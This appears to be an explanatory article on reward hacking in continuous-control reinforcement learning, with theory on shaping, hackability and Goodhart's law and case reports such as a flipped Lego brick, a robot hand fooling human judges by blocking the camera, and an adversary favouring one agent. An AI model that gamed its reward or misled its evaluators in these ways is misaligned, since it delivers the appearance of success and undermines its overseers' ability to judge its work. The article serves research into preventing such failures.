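# Unanticipated solutions found by reward-driven agents in continuous control tasks

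## Continuous control, rewards and what counts as an unanticipated solution

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward after each action, and a learning algorithm gradually shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. The designer writes the reward but doesn't show the agent how to do the task. In continuous control, the agent moves a simulated or real body, and each action is a list of real numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors, rather than a choice from a short list of legal moves, as in a board game.

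Reward-driven agents often reach a high score in a way their designers did not foresee. Such behaviour is called an unanticipated solution, whether it is welcome or unwelcome. A small simulated robot arm is enough to introduce the terms needed to classify these solutions.

### The loop, on a two-joint arm

The arm comes from a standard practice task called Reacher. Its two links move in a plane, with one hinge at the fixed base and another at the elbow. A target appears at a random spot, and the fingertip has to reach it. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* that the designer wants the arm to reach the target swiftly and then stay there. None of the usual rewards for Reacher expresses that goal exactly.

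At each time step t, the arm is in a state S_t, which includes the joint angles, their speeds and the position of the target. The agent picks an action A_t, which is a pair of torques, one per hinge. The simulator then computes the next state S_{t+1} and the reward R_{t+1}. In the version documented on the *Reacher* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used library of such tasks, each torque lies between −1 and 1 newton metre and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. An episode, meaning one attempt, lasts 50 steps, or one second.

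The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Starting positions vary and policies often include some randomness, so the quantity to maximise is the average return over many episodes. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) states the goal this way. The formula has no term for the designer's intention, which can influence the policy only through the rewards and the rules of the environment that produces the states.

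### What changes when actions are real numbers

Farama Foundation's *mo reacher* is a version of Reacher with only nine actions, because each of the two hinges gets full torque one way, full torque the other way, or none. An algorithm can estimate the return of all nine and take the best. With real-valued torques there are infinitely many pairs, so the algorithm can't check them one by one. Dividing the range into a few settings helps only for very simple bodies. Lillicrap and colleagues calculate that an arm with seven joints, like a human one, has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions at three settings per joint. At eleven settings per joint there are more than 19 million, and the algorithm would have to search them at every step.

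Their method, DDPG, avoids the list. One network, the actor, outputs a single action for each state. Another, the critic, estimates the return that will follow from a given action in a given state. Training adjusts the actor in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. The actor would otherwise output the same action every time it encountered a given state, so Lillicrap and colleagues add random noise to each action during training. Because bodies have inertia, pushes that reverse at every step mostly cancel out, so the noise changes gradually and a push in one direction tends to last for several steps.

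This kind of search is local. The agent tries small variations on what it already does and keeps those that seem to raise the return. Training can therefore build on a trick that is unlikely or makes little sense to a human, as long as random variation occasionally triggers it and the return rises a little when it does.

Real-valued actions also allow precision. In one episode of the one-second Reacher task, the agent chooses 50 pairs of torques, and each torque can take any value in its range. A policy can therefore learn to apply a particular force at a particular instant. Good motor control requires this precision, and so does exploiting a simulator quirk that appears only at a certain angle or speed.

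### What a physics simulator computes, and why contact is hard

Most training in continuous control happens in simulation, so the simulator's equations are the only physics the agent meets. A typical simulator has three main routines, as Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, set out. The first handles the motion of jointed rigid bodies, the next finds the places where bodies touch or overlap, and the last computes the contact forces. At each step the simulator solves an equation of the form

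M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

for the accelerations a. Here M describes how mass is distributed around the joints, c collects gravity and the effects of rotation, and τ holds the torques that the agent chose. The forces at points of contact are f, and Jᵀ converts them into their effect on the joints. The simulator multiplies the accelerations by the length of the step to update the speeds, and does the same with the new speeds to update the positions.

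While the arm touches nothing, f is zero and the rest is routine. Computing f becomes difficult once the arm pushes a box on the table. The documentation of MuJoCo, a physics engine that much of this research uses, calls the computation of f "the hard part" (MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter). Bodies in contact can push but not pull, they exert no force once separated, and friction resists sliding only up to a limit that depends on how hard they press together. So the forces depend on whether each contact separates, sticks or slides, which in turn depends on the forces. With friction at many contacts, finding a consistent answer is an NP-hard problem, one for which no known method is fast in every case.

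Physics engines therefore solve an easier problem. MuJoCo softens the contacts so that the problem has a single best solution, which standard methods find quickly. Beker and colleagues show the errors that simplifications of this kind cause. A simulated box pushed across a table lifts slightly off the surface, and it lifts more the faster it slides. A simulated pen held between two fingers creeps downward however hard the fingers squeeze. The same tutorial describes these simplified models as the default choice for reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulations may have to run at once.

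MuJoCo's documentation defends the choice on the grounds that real materials give a little, so an object resting on a soft surface should rise slightly when pushed sideways, and that the remaining errors are numerically small. That is probably a fair answer for an engineer checking a controller. It is less reassuring for training, because an optimiser runs through millions of steps and reinforces whatever raises the return, including a small error that it can trigger repeatedly. Some simulation errors are also large. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded a can accelerating from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step, after another engine, PhysX, reported an overlap that did not exist. They call motion a contact artifact when it starts at a contact but neither the robot's contact nor gravity accounts for it. *From Compliant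 to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) says that every engine makes some trade between realism, speed and robustness, and cites tests against real-world data in which the simulators of the time still failed to capture contact accurately.

### Three rewards for the same arm

Vasan and colleagues write the Reacher task in three ways. Let d be the distance from the fingertip to the target.

| Kind of reward | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
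|---|---|---|
| Dense | +1 inside the target, −d elsewhere | after 1,000 steps |
| Sparse | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | when the fingertip is at the target and almost still |

A dense reward varies at most steps, so even an arm that has never touched the target gets a signal that one movement was better than another. A sparse reward changes only on success, and an agent that never reaches the target has nothing to learn from. Vasan and colleagues describe the minimum-time reward, which never changes, as an extreme form of sparse reward. The agent can learn only from how long the episode lasted.

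The three rewards also score behaviours differently. Without discounting, if one arm spends 40 steps outside the target before staying inside and another spends 80, the sparse reward totals 960 and 920, a gap of about four per cent. The minimum-time reward totals −40 and −80. If the fingertip is on average 10 centimetres away during the approach, the dense reward totals 956 and 912. The distance term therefore barely alters the comparison, but it guides the arm early in training. Adding such guiding terms is called reward shaping. It speeds up learning here, although in Vasan and colleagues' experiments the minimum-time agents ended up controlling the arm better.

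Guiding terms can introduce preferences that nobody meant to express. The Farama Foundation version of Reacher uses −d − 0.1‖a‖², where a is now the pair of torques and the second term penalizes large ones. Full torque on both hinges lowers the reward by 0.2 per step, as much as a fingertip 20 centimetres from the target does. A designer who thinks of the task as "get there fast" has therefore also penalized effort. The reward in this standard task also had a bug for several versions. The code measured the distance before the physics step instead of after it, so the distance term did not yet reflect the action the agent had just taken.

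How an episode ends matters as much as the reward. If the minimum-time version ended as soon as the fingertip touched the target, at any speed, the best policy could swing the arm through the target at full speed, without staying there. Requiring near-zero speed rules this out. Similarly, if an attempt simply ended after 100 steps, an agent that never reached the target would lose only 100 points. In Vasan and colleagues' version, the arm instead moves to a new starting position while the target stays where it was and the step count continues, with an optional penalty for the reset. In their example, an agent that times out three times at 100 steps, loses 20 points for each reset and then needs 25 more steps gets a return of −385.

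All three formulas are proxy rewards, which are the rewards the agent trains on. The true reward measures what the designer wanted, which here is for the arm to arrive quickly and stay steady. Often nobody has written the true reward down, and people apply it by watching the arm and judging how well it does.

### Sorting the surprises

An unanticipated solution that satisfies the true reward is an acceptable novel solution. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised experts and proved pivotal in the game. A solution that scores well but fails the designer's purpose is reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for the same thing and define it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving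 the intended outcome.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories of unanticipated solutions from across machine learning, divides reward hacking into two types according to where the flaw lies. In a reward exploit, the reward is faulty. One robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down. In an environment exploit, the reward may be reasonable, but the simulator has a glitch or the designer left out a constraint. One simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers usually fix a reward exploit by rewriting the reward and an environment exploit by repairing the environment.

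Dharna and colleagues call the line between reward exploits and environment exploits "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment specify the task together. In Reacher, for example, the designer can stop the arm from whipping through the target by changing the rule for when an episode ends, which belongs to the environment, or by keeping that rule and subtracting a large penalty for speed on arrival, which belongs to the reward. Dharna and colleagues classify some of their own cases by the repair used. They file one set of game-playing agents under environment exploits because the researchers changed the boundary of the play area, and remark that a penalty would have put the same behaviour under reward exploits.

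Classifying a behaviour by how somebody later fixed it is awkward, because two laboratories could label the same behaviour differently. It helps to ask whether the trick would work in a perfectly accurate simulator. The Lego flip would, because real blocks turn over too, while a trick that depends on false contact forces would not. But some environment exploits also pass this test. Dharna and colleagues include a humanoid that glided along on its hips after researchers removed a termination condition that had ended the episode when the torso dropped too low. They attribute the glide to bugs in the physics engine, yet the only cause their account identifies is the missing rule. Better physics would not necessarily have prevented it. "Environment exploit" therefore covers two faults, wrong physics and absent rules, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

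It is even harder to tell a hack apart from an acceptable novel solution, because the answer depends on the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between them. They also point out that someone testing a learning algorithm may be pleased with a loophole, since finding it shows that the algorithm optimises well, while someone who needs stacked blocks will not be. Similarly, the hip-gliding humanoid's trainers were collecting as many different gaits as they could find, so they considered a way of moving that hardly used the feet a discovery, but anyone who had ordered a walking robot would have considered it a failure.

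## Theory: why the best-scoring behaviour can differ from the intended one

An unintended behaviour can earn the highest reward even when the simulator is accurate and the agent does nothing clever. Two small calculations show how.

### Circling and hovering

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

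Suppose a bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. On a circle of radius r metres around the start, the point nearest the goal is 2r metres closer to it than the farthest point. Each lap therefore earns 2r points, or 40 points at a radius of 20 metres. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once. Circling earns the same total after 25 laps, and each further lap adds another 40 points.

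Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for the last move into the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each earlier move toward it. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so stepping forward and back gains 1. Going straight from the far end to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, and each such detour adds another point. Without discounting, the agent always scores higher by delaying reaching the goal.

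Whether this reward is faulty depends on the discount factor γ, which people tend to treat as a setting of the learning algorithm. At γ = 0.99, going straight is worth about 103 and stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51, so the agent does better by going straight. At γ = 0.999, the values are about 106 and 501, so it does better by stepping back and forth.

In the second calculation, an arm earns 1 point for each step it spends near its target and 10 points once for finishing, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, hovering near the target for ever is worth

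1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100,

while finishing at once is worth 10. Hovering for n steps and then finishing is worth 100 − 90 × 0.99ⁿ, which rises with n, so each further delay pays. The bonus would have to exceed 100 to make prompt finishing the best choice, and at γ = 0.999 it would have to exceed 1,000. A time limit of 50 steps reduces the value of hovering to about 39.5, which is still well above 10.

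The same trap exists in spacecraft docking. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan et al., 2026) proves that if an agent is rewarded at a spot just outside the goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode with no further reward, then staying at that spot is a local optimum under any discounted objective. A local optimum is a behaviour that no small change improves, so an agent that searches locally can get stuck in one.

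Arora and colleagues also found that a safety measure alone can make avoiding the goal the best-scoring behaviour. In an existing method, each violation of a safety rule shrinks all later rewards, as if the episode might have ended at that moment. The speed limit for docking applies only close to the dock, so violating it shrinks rewards only where the agent has to go. Arora and colleagues calculate that if the chance of termination at the dock were 30% per step, hovering outside would be the better choice whenever its reward was more than 2.3% of the reward at the dock. A simulated small satellite trained with this method entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. When Arora and colleagues added a separate success signal that the safety rule couldn't shrink, the satellite completed the task in 79.4% of episodes, with slightly more violations.

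### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

The bicycle's designers wanted to speed up learning without changing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses allow this. The designer picks a potential Φ, a number for every state that rates how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the original reward,

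F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the episode starts. The other term shrinks to zero as N grows if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from a given start then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in some environments. A designer who assumes nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

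For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, moving a metre away from the goal then subtracts as much reward as moving a metre closer adds, so a full lap adds nothing overall. In Klassen's row of positions, the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 keep the 3-point bonus for a forward step but subtract 3 points for a step back. Going forward and back now loses 2 points instead of gaining 1.

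For the arm, let Φ be 10 near the target and 0 everywhere else, including the finished state, and let the bonus based on Φ replace the point per step. Arriving near the target then earns 9.9, and each step of hovering there loses 0.1. Arriving and hovering for ever gives a total discounted reward of exactly zero. Arriving and then finishing gives 9.9, because the last step adds the bonus of 10 for finishing and subtracts the potential of 10. Finishing therefore scores higher than hovering, and would do so with any other potential near the target.

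The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged covers only potential-based bonuses. The distance penalty in the usual Reacher rewards, −d at every step, is not a difference of potentials, so it can change which policy is best. If the wrong behaviour already scores best under the original reward, it will still score best after potential-based shaping.

### Episode ends and finite training

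Robot training usually runs in episodes, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) left over from potential-based shaping, where Φ is the potential, doesn't vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 990 and 109.9, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward. Setting the potential to zero at the state where an episode ends fixes this, and the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

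The potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode off, which is easy to forget. Suppose the arm's designer uses a potential of 100 near the target and sets it to zero for the finished state, but doesn't set it to zero when an episode is stopped after 50 steps. An arm that hovers near the target until the cut-off keeps 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60, while an arm that finishes promptly still gets 9.9. Hovering therefore scores higher than finishing again, even though the bonus was supposed to be harmless.

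Even when episode ends are handled correctly, the theorem is about the best policy, and training stops long before anyone can be sure of having found it. Many algorithms store a Q-value, an estimate of the return, for each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. This kind of shaping is in effect a first guess at the returns, so it affects what the agent tries early on and therefore what it finds in a limited time.

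An agent can fail to learn a good policy even when its reward shaping uses good value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true value of each square. When its Q-values started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. It learned quickly when they started at 0 and did better still at 0.01, although the best policy was the same in all four cases.

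Müller and Kudenko also show that a smoothly varying potential sometimes gives single steps a bonus of the wrong sign. Suppose the bicycle is 1,000 metres from its goal, the potential is minus the distance, and γ = 0.99. If it rides 5 metres away in one step, the bonus is 1,000 − 0.99 × 1,005, or about +5. Riding 5 metres closer earns about +15, so the right direction still gets the larger bonus, and over an endless ride the bonuses balance out. But an agent that has so far tried only the wrong direction receives a positive bonus and may repeat it. Müller and Kudenko remove some of these errors by adding a constant to the potential, but this also pushes the agent towards or away from every ending, good or bad.

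### When two rewards can disagree

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, which is more than a designer strictly needs. A proxy reward would be safe enough if it never ranked two policies the wrong way round, even if it failed to distinguish some of them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under two rewards. The rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

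J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. Small differences in the owner's values can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

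An unhackable pair of rewards is of little use if one reward is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. The main theorem is that no other unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies contains an open set. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes a policy whose action probabilities the agent can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

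The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The weights are the rewards, and later visits count less according to γ. A policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis per discounted count, and a reward is an arrow in that space. The return measures how far along the arrow the point lies. If two arrows differ in direction, some steps raise one return and lower the other. In a plane, with arrows one degree apart, two of the 360 degrees of direction do this. An open set of policies leaves room for a small step in every direction, including those, so the pair is hackable. Only arrows that point the same way avoid this, and they rank policies identically.

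Considering only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets. Considering only a finite set of policies does help. As the proxy arrow turns slowly away from the true one, it eventually reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, so the proxy no longer distinguishes them but doesn't yet rank any pair in the wrong order. A finite set has gaps between its points in which the arrow can turn without reversing a ranking, while an open set has no such gaps.

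Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy exists for every finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this claim was slightly too strong. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, any reward ranks the policies in one fixed order, in the reverse of that order, or all equally. The corrected theorem excludes this case, and the broader conclusions stand.

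Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, although a behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually harmless. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a milder test that is closer to what a robot's designer worries about, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it. The test applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

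### From finite tables to torques and simulators

The hackability theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current step. Reacher has real-valued angles, speeds and torques, so the theorem doesn't formally apply. Skalse and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

The underlying problem very probably carries over to continuous control. A finite task has only finitely many deterministic policies, and restricting the agent to them is one way to get an unhackable proxy. An arm's policy can change a torque by any small amount, so even its deterministic policies form a continuous range and this method is unavailable. A neural network of fixed size can't represent every policy, though, so the set of policies open to it may not be rich in the theorem's sense. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*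 includes a lemma that doesn't rely on this richness: if some small adjustment to a policy raises either the true or the proxy return and lowers the other, then the two returns rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper states the lemma for finite tasks, but the argument requires only that returns change smoothly with the policy, so it would also work for a network's weights. For a proxy to be unhackable, no such adjustment could exist for any policy, which seems hard to achieve with a handwritten reward.

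The paper is mainly about faulty simulators, and its definition covers the environment exploits in which the physics is wrong. Two models of the physics are exploitable, for a given reward, if they rank two policies in opposite orders. On rich sets of policies, this is again essentially unavoidable. Restricting the policies to a finite set no longer guarantees that it can be avoided, because the return depends on the physics in a more complicated way than on the reward. The paper does prove a weaker but more practical result. If small reversals are tolerable, there is a "safe horizon", a planning length within which larger reversals can't occur.

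It also partly clarifies the fuzzy line between reward exploits and environment exploits that Dharna and colleagues describe. If a faulty simulator ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, some faulty reward would rank them just as wrongly under the correct physics, so a designer can always describe the simulator fault for that pair as a reward fault. The reverse is not always possible, because there are reward mistakes that no change to the physics could reproduce.

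### Goodhart's law as geometry

When a reward function ranks two policies in the wrong order, training may or may not move from the better policy to the worse one. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, informally predicts that it often will. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when and why this happens, using the same space of visit counts.

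In a finite task, each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy reward moves the policy through this solid. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the policy roughly follows the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest. It starts inside the solid and moves in a straight line, and the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return, even if this lowers the true return.

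In a simple example, each possible behaviour is a point (x, y) in a square. Here x measures how well an arm reaches its target and y measures how fast it is moving when it gets there, both between −1 and 1. The designer wants a gentle arrival, so the true return is x − 0.5y. A proxy that rewards speed gives x + 0.5y. The directions in which these two returns increase fastest are about 53 degrees apart. Training starts at the centre of the square, (0, 0).

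| Position (x, y) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the edge (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Ends in the corner (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

As long as the arm can still improve at reaching, it gets better at reaching and faster at the same time, so the designer has good reason to trust the proxy. Once reaching can't improve any more, only the unwanted speed still raises the score.

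Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy reward harder. This happened in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated tasks. They drew the rewards at random, so the effect does not require an unusually bad choice of reward. For the same reason, the figure is little evidence of how often a reward that an engineer has thought about will go wrong.

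The designer can also use the geometry to decide when to stop training. Progress on the proxy slows each time the policy hits a face. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of its arrow. In the square, the proxy gains 1.12 per unit on the way to the edge and 0.5 along it. The threshold is 0.8 × 1.12, or about 0.9, so training stops at the edge, where the true return peaks. In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall in true return every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows.

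*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also plans for the worst case, but changes the training itself. It assumes a minimum correlation between proxy and true reward instead of a maximum angle, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. This improved worst-case returns in five test environments. Both methods require the designer to specify in advance how good the proxy is. For a robot arm with a neural-network policy, nobody can calculate the angle exactly, and training only loosely resembles steepest ascent in the space of visit counts.

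Another line of theory concerns the size of the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error and analyses the very highest proxy scores. A top score still indicates a good result if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, selecting for the score becomes useless and, in the worst case, makes the true result worse. Errors in physics engines are mostly small but occasionally enormous. Where a false contact can launch an object, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the highest speed score probably comes from the bug.

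*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a much more general theorem. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capability is sufficiently limited, some proxy with the same limited information can still lead to better results than the present ones, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". Both results agree with the picture of the square, where moderate optimisation helped and further optimisation hurt. But they leave "sufficiently" unquantified, so the designer of a walking robot can't use them to work out how much training is too much.

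### The written reward as evidence

These methods treat the gap between proxy and true reward as a single number. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) examines where the gap is likely to occur. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in them. The agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but as strong evidence only for similar situations.

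In their model, a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward:

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the proxy's behaviour there).

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the proxy the designer wrote.

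"Inverse Reward Design" uses as its main example a robot that has to reach a target, preferably on dirt rather than grass. The training map contains no lava. The true reward might ignore lava, or it might subtract 100 points for touching it. Both candidates give the robot's behaviour the same return on the training map, so the reward the designer wrote is no evidence for either. If they were equally likely before, they still are. When a new map does contain lava, a cautious robot goes around it to avoid the possible loss of 100 points, while a robot that took the written reward literally would drive straight through. The same reasoning helps when two sensors always agreed in training but disagree later. The designer's reward may have used only one of them, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both confirm.

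Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. Even there, they approximate the calculation, because doing it exactly is infeasible: it requires working out the behaviour that every possible proxy would produce. Robots with many joints would require much more computation.

The method also depends on the proxy reward having worked in training, but many of the surprises in continuous control happen during training. One of its approximations treats the behaviour that is optimal for the proxy in the training environment as a set of demonstrations by the designer. Applied to the first bicycle reward, it would treat riding in circles as a demonstration of what Randløv and Alstrøm wanted.

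## Case reports from simulated robots

The bicycle that circled its starting point is one of many such cases. Researchers train a simulated robot, see the return rise, then watch a recording and find the robot doing something they hadn't planned. A good report describes the task, the reward, the behaviour and the flaw that caused it. Some reports also describe a fix.

### Three ways to fail at stacking bricks

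Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and put it on another. The agent controlled the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and one in each of the gripper's three fingers. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the agent learned nothing because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so they added rewards for intermediate stages.

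| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The gripper is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick sits on the other one | 1 |

Two more terms increase smoothly, one as the gripper approaches the first brick and the other as the held brick approaches its place on the stack.

Popov and colleagues write that the grasping condition is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While they were still designing the reward, however, the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the program calculated the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Irpan (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning at Google Brain, identifies this point as the bottom face. That face rests on the table when the brick is upright and points at the ceiling when the brick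 is upside down, so a flip raises it by the full height of the brick. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures while designing the reward. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, although stacking earned more. At the values in the table, an arm that holds the brick for the last 50 steps earns 12.5 points, and an arm that has already stacked it earns 50. But the arm had to let go of the brick first, and it lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Small changes to the policy therefore lowered the return, and the agent was stuck in a local optimum.

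None of these failures was final. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

### A hand in front of the camera

If handwritten rewards contain mistakes like this, one alternative is to let people judge the behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to give each moment of a clip a reward that explained the choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

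exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two options with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises an option's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward, so its proxy reward is a model of what people like to see.

The judges can only use what the camera shows them. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because viewers can't see torques. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same method, describes a worse consequence, in which a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. Presumably the judges preferred those clips, the predictor learned to reward them, and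 the agent produced more of them. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth, and they report that this fixed the problem.

The method has two defences against bad judgements, and neither would have helped much here. Christiano and colleagues designed the predictor to allow for people answering at random 10% of the time, which covers occasional slips but not a mistake that every viewer makes in the same direction. They also kept asking for new comparisons during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons can correct that error because viewers can see that the agent isn't scoring. With the hand, new comparisons from the same camera angle would have repeated the original mistake.

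### An adversary that picked on one agent

Another way to avoid writing a detailed reward is to use the scores of other agents. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains three agents together. An adversary designs tasks, and two players, called the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The adversary and the antagonist both earn

antagonist's return − protagonist's return,

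and the protagonist learns to make this difference small. An impossible task earns the adversary nothing, because both players fail. A trivial one earns nothing either, because both succeed. The adversary should therefore choose tasks that are possible but that the protagonist can't yet do.

Dharna and colleagues report that Dennis's team tried to train a simulated robot with an adversary that could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. Training failed. The adversary appeared to recognise whether it was facing the protagonist or the antagonist, because it made the task noticeably harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist.

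The adversary can increase its reward by handicapping only the protagonist. If the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 60 under equal treatment, the adversary earns the difference, 20. If it leaves the antagonist alone and stiffens the joint until the protagonist scores only 10, it earns 70, although the antagonist has learned nothing new and the protagonist has had no useful practice. The formula measures a difference in skill only if both players face the same task, and an adversary that acts during the attempt can give them different tasks.

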